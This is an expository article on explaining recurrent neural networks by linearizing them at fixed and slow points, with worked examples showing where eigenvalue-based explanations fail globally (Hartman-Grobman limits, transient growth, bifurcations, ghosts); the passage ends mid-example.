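# When local linear explanations of network dynamics mislead about global behavior

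## How a recurrent network is explained by linearizing it

In a recurrent neural network, units feed their activity back into one another, so the network's behavior at each moment depends on its recent past as well as its input. Engineers use recurrent networks for speech, text and other sequences, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of what a brain circuit might be doing. Training specifies what a network should output but not how it should compute it, and a network of a thousand units can have a million connection weights, which nobody can read like a program. To explain the computation, researchers usually find the states at which the activity stops changing, approximate the network near each one with a much simpler linear system, and infer the computation from those systems. These approximations cover only a few small regions around those states, but people mostly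 want to know how the whole network behaves, including what it will do from another starting state, after a long time, or under a different input.

### States, fixed points and eigenvalues

The state of a network is the list of its units' activities at one moment. For a network of a thousand units, the state is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The network is a rule for moving this point, and the path the point takes is its trajectory. Some networks move it in discrete steps, h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)), where h is the state and u is the input. Others move it continuously, with velocity dx/dt = F(x, u), where x is the state.

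A fixed point is a state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. At a slow point, the state moves, but very little. How a state near either kind of point changes depends on the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each component of the update changes when each component of the state changes slightly. Linearization means treating these derivatives as if they were the same everywhere.

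Linearizing helps because most linear systems can be split into independent directions, each with its own eigenvalue. In a network that moves in steps, the eigenvalue multiplies a disturbance along that direction at each step, so the disturbance shrinks by a tenth per step at 0.9 and grows by a tenth at 1.1. In a continuous-time network, the eigenvalue is a rate, negative for shrinking and positive for growing. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, in which case the state spirals around the point.

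A fixed point is an attractor if small displacements from it shrink in every direction, and a saddle if they shrink in some directions and grow in others. The starting states that end at one attractor make up its basin of attraction, like the land that drains into one lake, and the boundary between two basins is a separatrix, like a watershed. A saddle is like a mountain pass, which lies on a watershed, so saddles are useful for understanding how a network switches from one attractor to another.

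The landscape image fails for a limit cycle, an isolated closed loop that the state runs around again and again, as a pendulum clock repeats its swing, because water can't flow downhill in a circle. The image can illustrate a bifurcation, which is a qualitative change in the possible long-run behaviors when a parameter crosses a critical value. For example, if the land tilts slowly, one of the lakes drains permanently at a certain angle.

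Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, the paper behind the procedure now in general use, give an example small enough to work by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both velocities are zero at three states: (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (½, −1), and its eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Small displacements grow along one direction and shrink along the other, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two states both eigenvalues equal −1, which makes them attractors. The linear system at the origin predicts that a state slightly off the saddle will accelerate away from it forever, growing as e^(0.37t). In the full system the state slows down and settles at one of the attractors, and the Jacobian at the origin does not indicate where either attractor lies.

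### Searching for the places where activity stands still

With two variables one can solve for the fixed points. With a thousand one has to search. Attractors are easy, since it is often enough to let the network run until it settles, and running the dynamics backwards finds the points that repel in every direction. Neither trick finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimization. They define

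q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

half the squared speed of the state at x, which is the formula for the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. (For a network that moves in steps, the speed is the length of F(h) − h.) The function q is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, and it is small at slow points. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the trained network on its task, record the states it passes through, and draw a random sample of them as starting states.
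2. From each starting state, let a numerical optimizer move downhill on q. This path is not one that the network itself would take, and so it can end at a saddle that the network's own motion would carry it away from.
3. Sort the results. Where q has fallen to the optimizer's numerical tolerance, count the state as a fixed point. Where the descent stops at a small but nonzero value, or passes below a chosen cutoff, count it as a slow point.
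4. Compute the Jacobian at each. In the networks of the 2013 paper the entry for units i and j is the weight from j to i times the slope of unit j's response curve, with 1 subtracted on the diagonal because each unit's activity leaks away.
5. Read the eigenvalues: how many directions grow, how many are close to neutral, which ones rotate and how fast.

Sussillo and Barak kept the slow points for practical reasons. A network that must hold a value for half a minute does not need a state that never changes, and noise would make such a state indistinguishable from a slow point. The linear system around a slow point has an extra constant term, the residual drift, which they found negligible in practice. Whether the approximation is valid depends on how that drift and the curvature of F compare with the linear part.

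Two choices in this procedure strongly affect which points it finds. The search starts from states on the network's ordinary trajectories, so it is thorough where the network usually goes but may miss points elsewhere, and no number of starts can guarantee that the list is complete. The analyst must also fix the input, at zero or some other value, before q can be computed, so all the points found are specific to that input.

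### The network that stores three bits

The best-known application is a memory task for a network with three input channels and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two. The three outputs are independent bits, so the network must be able to store 2³ = 8 different memories.

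Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units to do this. They changed only the output weights, but because the outputs fed back into the network, this also reshaped its dynamics. They then drove the network through all 24 one-bit switches (three from each of the eight memories), drew 600 states at random from those trajectories, and minimized q starting from each state with the input switched off. The 600 searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points.

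Eight of the 26 fixed points were attractors, one for each memory. Plotted along the three main directions of the network's activity, they sit roughly at the corners of a cube. Sixteen were saddles with one growing direction and 999 shrinking ones. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just off such a saddle, it went to one of two memories, depending on the side. A cube has only twelve edges, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed by hand to store patterns. The last two fixed points had four growing directions each. Trajectories from them appeared to connect three memories, "with no obvious utility".

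A saddle with one growing direction draws in states from a large region along its 999 shrinking directions and then sends them one of two ways. This suggests that an input pulse flips a bit by pushing the state across a boundary that runs through the saddle and separates the two memories. But finding a saddle between two memories does not show that the network uses it to switch. Sussillo and Barak tested this on one switch, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). They raised the height of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments and followed the full nonlinear network each time. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle, and past a certain height it went to the new memory instead of returning to the old one.

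The pulse test is good evidence because it varies a cause and tracks the effect in the real network rather than in a linear approximation, though it covers only one of the 24 switches. It also shows where the linear systems stop being enough. The Jacobians were used to classify the 26 points, but connecting those points into an explanation took simulations of the complete network, some started beside the saddles and others run with weaker pulses.

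### The same procedure today

The method has changed little. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural network models, presents minimizing q and reading the Jacobian as an established line of work whose standard findings are point attractors, lines of attracting points and saddles. Researchers differ in how widely they search. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states for each rhythm: the average activity and five slight perturbations of it. Such a search can find the fixed point nearest the average but reveals little about what else exists.

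By contrast, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, started their search for fixed points from more than 25,000 states. Their networks read a request word by word and sort it into one of seven intents, such as playing music or rating a book. The states reached at the last word formed seven clean clusters, one for each intent. Yet the four networks whose fixed points they list had only three to five attractors each, plus a varying number of saddles. These networks therefore don't have one attractor for each answer, as in the memory task. They don't need to, because they give their answer at the last word, whether or not the state has settled by then.

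### Three things the explanation may be taken to claim

An explanation based on fixed points and eigenvalues can be read as a claim about states near those points, about the rest of state space, or about the network under other inputs or with other weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, and papers often switch between them without saying so.

Close to a fixed point, the eigenvalues predict whether small disturbances fade or grow, and how fast. Much current work uses little more than this. Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, trained working-memory networks whose connections they constrained with brain-scan data from 92 people, about half of them with schizophrenia. For each delay period, when the network has to hold a stimulus in memory, they minimized q from 1,000 sampled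 states, kept the 100 slowest results, and averaged their largest eigenvalues. This average was lower in networks built from brains with a more differentiated large-scale organization (rank correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 for the two delays). The result concerns very small disturbances. How large a disturbance a memory can survive depends on the distance to the edge of the basin, which the eigenvalues at the slow point don't measure.

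In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025), one of whom co-invented the method, write that fixed points alone do not capture the global organization of a system with several attractors. They add that linearizing around those points cannot predict the response to a push large enough to cross a basin boundary. Their example is a three-unit network that stores two bits. A push aimed straight at the desired memory did not move the network there, but a push of the same size, aimed using knowledge of the boundary, switched the network to a different memory.

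Claims about distant states therefore need a separate check. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) includes one for the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network of 4,096 units that classifies a picture by updating its state 50 times over a fixed set of image features. Hannagan froze everything in the update except the state and ran the resulting map repeatedly. It settled to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, and all of these fixed points were attracting. Attraction guarantees only that nearby states converge, so Hannagan also restarted the map 3,456 times, from random states and from states belonging to other images. Every run reached the same fixed point as before. This does not rule out a second basin in 4,096 dimensions, but a large one would probably have shown up.

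The frozen map's fixed point also depends closely on the conditions that were frozen. In the working network, the memory changes at every update, and the fixed point moves with it. The state lags behind, with an average distance of 41.4 to the current fixed point and 5.9 to the previous one.

Sussillo and Barak had found a milder form of the same dependence. They trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, with a constant input that specified which. The search found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, but only when that input was present. The rotation speed in the eigenvalues agreed surprisingly closely with the target frequency, given that the state circled far from the fixed point, but each of the 51 inputs needed its own analysis.

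Al Mubasher and Awad report that networks trained on the same task tend to arrive at the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. If that always held, analyzing one network would be enough to explain them all. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested this on the three-bit memory task. Their ordinary network had the familiar cube of attractors with saddles along its edges. They then trained further networks with a penalty for activity from which a linear formula could predict the earlier network's activity. The first of these performed the task with slight imperfections and had no stable fixed point at any of the eight memories; its state oscillated instead. The second had fixed points at the corners of the cube, but all were unstable, and it did somewhat better than the ordinary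 networks when the input was very noisy. The cube of attractors therefore explains how one set of weights stores three bits, and ordinary training seems to favor such weights, but the task does not require them.

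## What theorems guarantee about a linear approximation, and where the guarantee ends

Researchers who explain a network through its fixed points usually justify this method with the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a nonlinear system resembles its linearization close to most fixed points. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the theorem as support for the method, but says nothing guarantees that the method will succeed on a given network. How much of a network's behavior the theorem covers depends on the kind of resemblance and on the size of the region around each fixed point where it holds.

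### The Hartman-Grobman theorem

Let dx/dt = F(x), where F has continuous derivatives, and let A be the Jacobian at a fixed point x*. Suppose that no eigenvalue of A has real part zero, so that x* is hyperbolic. Then there are a neighborhood U of x*, a neighborhood V of the origin, and a continuous map H from U onto V, with a continuous inverse, such that

H(φ(t, x)) = e^(At) H(x)

for as long as the trajectory stays in U. Here φ(t, x) is the state that the network reaches from x after time t, and e^(At) moves a state forward by time t in the linear system. Running the network and then applying H therefore gives the same result as applying H first and then running the linear system. The theorem also holds for networks that move in steps, if the update is smooth and invertible and no eigenvalue has absolute value exactly 1.

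The map H can stretch the state space near x* but cannot tear or fold it. So if the linear system is a saddle with one growing direction, the network's trajectories near x* form the same pattern, possibly distorted.

The theorem gives no radius for U. The proof in *The Hartman-Grobman Theorem* (Treibergs, 2012), a set of lecture slides, shows what the radius depends on. It splits the network's movement over one unit of time into a linear part and a remainder, and works only in a ball so small that the remainder and its derivatives stay below a bound. This bound is at most e^α − 1, where α is a positive number smaller than the distance of every eigenvalue's real part from zero. If one eigenvalue is −0.01, the bound is below about 0.01. The region this proof covers therefore shrinks as a fixed point gets closer to neutral, and networks that hold memories often have almost neutral directions.

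H also need not preserve speeds. Treibergs notes that two hyperbolic systems match locally whenever they have the same number of shrinking directions. For example, y = x¹⁰⁰ (with the sign of x restored) converts dx/dt = −x into dy/dt = −100y, which decays a hundred times faster. H need not preserve rotation either. Hanche-Olsen (2007), in *Linearization at equilibrium points*, gives a map that turns each point of the plane about the origin by an angle that grows without limit as the point approaches the origin. This map converts a system whose trajectories run straight into the origin into one whose trajectories spiral in.

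H preserves rates only if it and its inverse are differentiable. Hartman proved that such an H exists if F has continuous second derivatives and the fixed point attracts, or repels, in every direction. This stronger theorem justifies reading decay rates off the eigenvalues at an attractor.

A saddle may have no differentiable H. Newhouse (2015), in *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman*, recounts Hartman's three-variable example. One version multiplies x by 4 and z by ½ at each step and replaces y with 2(y + εxz), where ε is any nonzero constant. After n steps the second variable is 2ⁿ(y + nεxz), while the linear prediction is 2ⁿy, so the error relative to the prediction grows with every step. Newhouse proves that a differentiable H exists if the growing rates are close enough to each other and the shrinking rates are too. A saddle with one direction that shrinks by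 1% per step and another that halves does not meet this condition. It may still have a differentiable H, but this theorem does not guarantee one.

Newhouse also calls the basic theorem inadequate for trajectories that travel far from a fixed point and later return to its neighborhood. The state of a memory network follows such a trajectory whenever one input pulse flips a bit and another flips it back.

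### One region, one fixed point

A linear system with no neutral direction has exactly one fixed point, the origin, and no cycles, because every other trajectory eventually converges to the origin or moves away from it for good. The map H carries fixed points to fixed points and cycles to cycles, so any region that H matches to such a linear system contains exactly one fixed point and no cycles.

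Even with neutral directions, a linear system can't have several isolated fixed points or a limit cycle. If it has more than one fixed point, its fixed points fill a whole line, plane or larger flat space. If it has a closed loop, it also has a scaled copy of that loop at every size, so the loop isn't isolated, as a limit cycle must be. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, conclude that in a trained network, a region where the linear description holds cannot contain several isolated fixed points, a periodic orbit, a chaotic attractor, or a transition between any of these. The three-bit memory network has 26 fixed points, so it needs at least 26 separate regions, and the theorem does not cover the trajectories from one region to the next.

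Some methods add variables in search of a larger linear system that reproduces the nonlinear one. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (2023) proves that if a connected state space contains an attractor that does not attract every state, no continuous one-to-one map can place the whole system inside a linear one, however many variables the linear system has. For example, no such map exists for a network with two stable memories.

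Within a single basin of attraction, however, the match can extend much further than the original theorem guarantees. Wang's *A Global Hartman-Grobman Theorem* (2020) shows that if all eigenvalues at a fixed point have negative real parts, H can cover the point's entire basin. *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator, Spectral Expansions in Functional Spaces* (2017) presents the same extension and notes that at a saddle the match is local and may last only a finite time.

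One can extend H to a distant state by simulating the network from that state until it enters the small region where H already exists, then running the linear system backward for the same length of time. But this simulation already shows where the network goes from that state. The construction also stretches distances without limit near the edge of the basin. Analysts of trained networks normally skip H and apply the linear system in the network's own coordinates, which is accurate only for small displacements.

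### A one-neuron network with two memories

A single unit that excites itself with weight 2 is enough to show the difference:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The velocity is zero at x = 0 and at about x = −1.915 and x = 1.915. The derivative of the velocity is 1 at the middle point and −0.83 at the outer two. The middle point is therefore unstable and the outer ones are attractors, so the unit can store one bit. (This assumes no other input. A large enough constant input would remove one of the two memories.)

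The linearization at −1.915 predicts that a kick of any size decays as e^(−0.83t). For a kick of 2, which moves the state to 0.085, it predicts that less than 2% of the displacement remains after five units of time. In the actual network, the velocity at 0.085 is positive, and the state continues to the other memory at 1.915. The state also ends up there after any rightward kick larger than 1.915, the distance from the starting memory to the unstable point at 0. This threshold cannot be determined from the eigenvalue −0.83.

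For a slightly smaller kick, the linear system gets the timing wrong. A kick of 1.9 leaves the state at −0.015, still on the original side of 0, so it returns to −1.915. The linear system predicts that the displacement will halve in 0.83 units of time, but the network takes about 4.5 because the state moves very slowly near 0. The extended theorem still applies, since the whole half-line x < 0 is one basin, but H must map the state −0.015 to a linear displacement much larger than 1.9.

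### Neutral directions

The theorem excludes eigenvalues with real part zero because in those directions the linear part does not determine what happens. Two one-variable systems make this plain:

dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³.

The systems dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ both have a fixed point at 0. Their right-hand sides have derivative 0 there, so both have the linearization dx/dt = 0, which predicts that a displaced state stays where it is. In the first system, every state approaches 0, but slowly. A state that starts at 1 is still at about 0.1 after 50 units of time. In the second, a state that starts at 0.1 moves away from 0 and grows without bound as time approaches 50.

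Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, prove that a continuous linearizing map H exists near every fixed point that attracts all nearby states, whether or not the point is hyperbolic. H covers the whole basin if trajectories can run for all time in both directions. The system dx/dt = −x³ shows how little this may help. The map y = e^(−1/(2x²)), given the sign of x, turns the system into dy/dt = −y, but sends x = 0.1 to y ≈ 2 × 10⁻²². Kvalheim and Sontag also show that the original system can be matched to any stable linear system of the same dimension, so the match gives no information about speeds. Using the theorem also requires knowing beforehand that the fixed point attracts nearby states, which a zero eigenvalue cannot establish.

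Trained networks come close to this case. Smith and colleagues trained networks together with a linear approximation on the three-bit task, and the eight fixed points that stored the memories typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, the neutral value for a network that updates in discrete steps. They write that the gap in the theorem has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. This is plausible for short tasks, because the state changes little along a neutral or nearly neutral direction over a few dozen steps. Their experience is weaker support for claims about how long a memory will last, because over longer times small nonlinear terms can decide whether the state returns to the fixed point or drifts away.

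### Disturbances that grow before they decay

Even if every eigenvalue is safely negative, a small disturbance can carry the state out of the region where the linear system is accurate. Take the linear system whose matrix has the rows (−1, 40) and (0, −2):

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 40x₂

dx₂/dt = −2x₂

The linear system x′ = −x + 40y, y′ = −2y has eigenvalues −1 and −2, so every disturbance eventually dies out. If the system starts at (0, 1), y decays as e^(−2t) and drives x, which follows 40(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). At t ≈ 0.69, x peaks at 10, ten times the size of the original disturbance.

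The cause is the small angle between the eigenvectors, the two directions along which the system only shrinks. They are (1, 0) and (−40, 1), which lie along lines less than 1.5 degrees apart. The starting state (0, 1) is the sum of (40, 0) and (−40, 1), two long vectors that nearly cancel. The second shrinks twice as fast as the first, so it soon leaves much of the first uncancelled. In *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, Josić and Rosenbaum derive an exact condition for this growth in two-variable systems with distinct negative eigenvalues. If p is the slower rate divided by the faster and δ is the angle between the eigenvectors, some disturbances grow at first exactly when sin δ < (1 − p)/(1 + p). Here p is ½ and sin δ is 0.025, well under the limit of ⅓.

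If this matrix were the Jacobian at an attractor of a tanh network, the linear system would peak far outside the range where tanh is nearly linear. The network's state might then return by another path or cross into another basin. Checking for this risk requires the full matrix, not just its eigenvalues. If the sum of the matrix and its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) has a positive eigenvalue, some disturbance initially moves away from the fixed point.

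The same test can support a global conclusion when it holds at every state, not just at a fixed point. Markus and Yamabe (1960), in *Global Stability Criteria for Differential Systems*, prove that if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian plus its transpose stay below some fixed negative number everywhere, the system has exactly one fixed point and every trajectory approaches it. The one-neuron network passes if its weight is less than 1, because the derivative of its velocity is then negative at every state. With weight 2 the network has two memories, so it must fail the test somewhere, and it does so near 0. The criterion can therefore be used to prove that a network always settles to the same state, but not to explain why it settles to one of several possible states.

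### When the input does not stay constant

Before searching for fixed points, an analyst freezes the input. Real inputs change, and then so does the Jacobian along the network's path. It might seem that if the linear system at every frozen moment is stable, the changing system must be stable as well. Markus and Yamabe give a counterexample with two variables, whose matrix at time t has the rows

(−1 + 1.5 cos² t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)

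(−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin² t).

The system's matrix changes with time, but its eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√7)/4 at every t, with real part −¼. If the matrix were frozen at any moment, solutions would spiral into the origin. Yet the actual system has the solution e^(t/2)(−cos t, sin t), which spirals outward and grows about 150-fold in ten units of time.

Josić and Rosenbaum explain this with the same temporary growth. The matrix at time t is the matrix at time 0 rotated clockwise by t radians. At any moment, the frozen system pushes states outward in some directions and inward in others. If the system stayed frozen, the state would soon turn into an inward direction, but the rotation carries the outward direction along with the state. In coordinates that rotate with the matrix, the system has constant eigenvalues −1 and ½, and the positive one accounts for the growth.

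With the same starting matrix and direction of rotation, the state grows only when the rotation speed is between about 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time, as the eigenvalues in rotating coordinates show. At lower speeds the state has time to turn inward, and at higher speeds the outward direction turns too fast for the state to follow. *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems* (Hill and Ilchmann, 2009) gives general estimates of stability based on how fast the matrix changes and how fast the frozen systems decay. Analysis with a frozen input is thus reliable when the input changes slowly enough compared with how fast the network recovers.

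Eigenvalues can also suggest instability in a system that is stable. Josić and Rosenbaum describe a time-varying system whose eigenvalues are always 2 and −13. Frozen at any moment, it is a saddle, yet all its solutions decay to zero. They also show how to build examples of misleading eigenvalues in discrete time.

Finding a stable fixed point at each of many constant inputs shows what a trained network would do if each input lasted, but not whether the network remains stable while the input moves between those values. In the three-bit task, Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points with the input switched off, so the points they found describe the network only between pulses. They listed analyzing networks while the input changes as a future extension.

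### Conditions for linearizing at a slow point

The theorem requires a fixed point, but many published explanations also linearize at slow points. Sussillo and Barak justify this by expanding the velocity at a small displacement δ from a state x:

F(x + δ) = F(x) + F′(x)δ + ½δF″(x)δ + …

The first term is the drift at x, the second is the linear part, with F′ as the Jacobian, and the third measures curvature. For the linear part to dominate, they require

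|F′(x)δ| > |F(x)|

|F′(x)δ| > |½δF″(x)δ|.

At a fixed point, the drift F(x) is zero, so if the Jacobian has no neutral direction, the linear term exceeds both the drift and the curvature term for all sufficiently small nonzero displacements. At a slow point, the drift is not zero, so the displacement must be large enough for the linear term to exceed the drift and small enough for it to exceed the curvature term. The states that meet both conditions form a rough ring around the slow point, which excludes the slow point itself.

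There may be no displacement at which the linear term is larger than both the constant drift and the higher-order terms. In one variable, suppose the velocity at displacement δ is 0.001 − 0.1δ + δ². The linear term is then the largest for sizes of δ between 0.01 and 0.1. If the slope is −0.01 instead of −0.1, the size of δ would have to be both above 0.1 and below 0.01, which is impossible. Nearly neutral directions, where the slope is close to zero, are therefore the hardest to linearize at a slow point. If the search ends at a local minimum of q where the speed is not zero, the Jacobian must have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, because the gradient of q is zero there. Along the corresponding eigenvector, the linear term vanishes and leaves only the drift and the higher-order terms.

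Near a slow point x_s, the approximate system is

dδ/dt = F′(x_s)δ + F(x_s),

in which the drift F(x_s) acts like a constant input. Dropping this term makes the slow point look like a fixed point. Keeping it can also mislead, because the linear system may then have a fixed point of its own some distance away. In the one-variable example with slope −0.1, that point lies at δ = 0.01, and the full system does have a fixed point nearby, at 0.011. With slope −0.01 the linear system has a fixed point at δ = 0.1, but the full system has none at all.

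The size of the constant term depends on the cutoff for q, so it may not always be as negligible as Sussillo and Barak found it. In a 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two input pulses, they counted states with q up to 10⁻⁴ as slow. Since q is half the squared speed, this cutoff allows a speed of 0.014. At that speed a state would move 0.42 during a 30-second trial, compared with 0.013 at q = 10⁻⁷. Even the smaller drift became visible when they ran the network for 1,000 seconds from states with q below 10⁻⁷, and two true fixed points shaped its direction, so a term that is negligible during a trial can still determine where the network ends up.

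They also tested the curvature condition on the network that produced sine waves. For all 51 frequencies, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one, which helps explain why the eigenvalues predicted the frequencies so well. But the quadratic term could still be half as large as the linear one. Both inequalities also concern the velocity at one moment, and small errors in velocity can add up along a trajectory.

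Marraffa and colleagues reject linearizing around slow points. They object that researchers choose the cutoff for slow points subjectively, and that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow points. The second objection is right if validity means a match of the Hartman-Grobman kind. Close enough to any moving state, however slow, a smooth change of coordinates turns the trajectories into parallel lines, regardless of the eigenvalues. A slow point is therefore not an attractor even when all its eigenvalues are negative, nor a saddle when one is positive.

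Sussillo and Barak claim only that the linear terms approximate the velocity well in a limited region over a limited time. This can be true at a slow point, and one can check it by computing the constant, linear and quadratic terms of the Taylor expansion. A sound explanation based on slow points should therefore state the range of displacements and the length of time for which the approximation holds. Such an explanation cannot support a conclusion about where the network finally settles.

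### Two Jacobians for the same network

An analyst must also choose which variables to linearize. One can describe a unit by its activation x, the total input it receives, or by its activity r = g(x), the output after its response curve g. For a network that moves in steps, with weight matrix W and input u, the two descriptions are

x(t+1) = W g(x(t)) + u(t)

r(t+1) = g(W r(t) + u(t)).

*Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks* (Pagan, Valente and colleagues, 2023) shows that the first has the Jacobian WD and the second DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the units' gains, the slopes of their response curves at the fixed point. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. The linear systems describe the same dynamics, because multiplying by D converts the trajectories of the first into those of the second.

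For instance, let W have the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), and let the gains be 1 and 0.1. The Jacobians for activations and activities both have a largest eigenvalue of 0.53. In the slowest-decaying pattern, the second unit's share is 83% of the first unit's in activations but only 8% in activities. An analyst might therefore conclude from the activation Jacobian that both units carry the memory, and from the activity Jacobian that the first unit carries nearly all of it. The angles between eigenvectors also differ, which changes the amount of temporary growth. The speed at a slow point differs too, so a state may pass a speed cutoff in one description and fail it in the other.

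The choice also affects what the analysis can reveal about inputs. The input enters the linear system for activations as u and the one for activities as Du. If a constant signal indicates which of two tasks the network should perform, it can change the gains and so the effect of every other input. Pagan and colleagues point out that this change is directly visible only in the system for activities. In a 2013 study of context-dependent decisions, Valerio Mante and colleagues used the system for activations, so they did not examine whether context changed the effect of the inputs.

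## How a small change of input or weights can replace one behavior by another

Linearizing a trained network requires fixing one input and one set of weights. A small change to either normally moves each fixed point slightly without changing its type, and the Jacobian can be used to predict how far the point moves. At certain critical values, however, a fixed point disappears, splits or gives way to an oscillation, and the linear system from before the change contains no sign of this. A short calculation shows where this happens in the one-neuron network with two memories.

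### The input that erases a memory

A constant input b turns the neuron's equation into

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + b.

The velocity is zero wherever b = x − 2 tanh(x). When b = 0, the two memories are at −1.915 and 1.915, and the unstable point is at 0. As b grows, the low memory moves up and the unstable point moves down until they meet. There, the derivative of the velocity, 1 − 2 tanh²(x), is zero, so tanh(x) = −0.707 and x = −0.881. Substituting this x into the formula gives b = −0.881 + 1.414 = 0.533.

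This is a fold. For any larger input, both points are gone and the neuron's only fixed point is the high memory. By symmetry, an input below −0.533 erases the high memory instead.

The linearization at b = 0 approximates the velocity near the low memory as −0.834 times the displacement, plus b, so its resting state shifts by b/0.834.

| Input b | Low memory predicted from b = 0 | Actual low memory | Eigenvalue there | Distance to the unstable point |
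|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.915 | −1.915 | −0.83 | 1.92 |
| 0.2 | −1.675 | −1.661 | −0.73 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | −1.435 | −1.346 | −0.52 | 0.89 |
| 0.53 | −1.279 | −0.945 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.54 | −1.267 | none | none | none |

The prediction is accurate to within 0.02 at b = 0.2 but off by a third of a unit at b = 0.53. At b = 0.54, the predicted low memory is near −1.27, but that state no longer exists, and the neuron moves to about 2.51.

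Recomputing the Jacobian closer to the fold helps only partly. At b = 0.53 the eigenvalue has shrunk to −0.09, a sign that the memory is weak. But the linear system computed there still has a resting state near −0.83 at b = 0.54, because changing b in that system can only shift the resting state, not remove it.

After the input is switched off, the neuron stays at the high memory until an input below −0.533 arrives. A pulse can therefore store a bit that remains after the pulse ends.

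A change of weight can have the same effect. If the neuron excites itself with a weight w greater than 1, the low memory vanishes at

b = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w).

At b = 0.5 the low memory exists when w is 2 but not when w is 1.95, a reduction of 2.5%.

Trained networks can also operate this close to a fold. In a decision network that Marraffa and colleagues analyzed, four folds occur as one sensory input rises from −0.015 to 0.020, a small part of the range they examined, −0.15 to 0.15. The attractors for the two choices stay in place throughout. But at zero input, another attractor also pulls in trajectories, and slightly stronger inputs remove it.

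### Pitchforks, Hopf bifurcations and vanishing cycles

Suppose the neuron receives no input and its weight w rises past 1. Below 1, its only fixed point is an attractor at 0. The eigenvalue there is w − 1, so above 1 this point is unstable, and an attractor lies on either side of it. This is a pitchfork bifurcation. At w = 1.1, the linear system at 0 predicts that a small displacement will grow forever, but the neuron's state settles at about 0.55 or −0.55. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) found that a pitchfork bifurcation and then a series of fold bifurcations created the memories of an 81-neuron network during learning.

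A pitchfork requires symmetry between positive and negative states. A small input of 0.05 breaks that symmetry, so the neuron's one fixed point moves smoothly up toward the high memory as w grows. The low memory appears separately, through a fold at w ≈ 1.18.

In a Hopf bifurcation, the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues changes from negative to positive, and a limit cycle appears or disappears around the fixed point. *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours* (Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge, 2026) gives a two-variable example in which this happens when a parameter reaches 2. Below 2, the state spirals into the fixed point. When the parameter is 3, the state would spiral outward forever if the system were linear, but it actually settles on a circle of radius 1.

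Dack and colleagues trained a simulated network of chemical reactions, built like a recurrent neural network, to reproduce this behavior. The trained network also had a Hopf bifurcation, but at a parameter value of about 2.14. At 2.1, the original system therefore oscillates while the trained network comes to rest. Near a bifurcation, a small approximation error can produce a different kind of behavior.

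Eigenvalues at fixed points do not reveal every bifurcation. Another system that Dack and colleagues used has a stable limit cycle when its parameter is 1.9 but not when it is 2.1. At 2, the cycle merges with a homoclinic orbit, a trajectory that leaves a saddle and returns to it. Computing the Jacobians at 1.9 and 2.1 gives the same three types of fixed point: a saddle, an attractor and an unstable spiral. An analyst who compared only the fixed points would therefore see no reason for the cycle to disappear.

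### Ghosts

Just past a fold, the network still slows down near where the fixed point used to be, in a region called the ghost of the fixed point. In the neuron with b = 0.54, the velocity at −0.881 is only 0.007, and a state that starts where the low memory was before the input takes about 42 units of time to reach 0. If the input ends before then, the neuron returns to the low memory, because without input the boundary between the memories is at 0. An input of 0.54 therefore flips the bit if it lasts 45 units of time but not if it lasts 40, even though the low memory doesn't exist while the input is on.

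Sussillo and Barak illustrate ghosts with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

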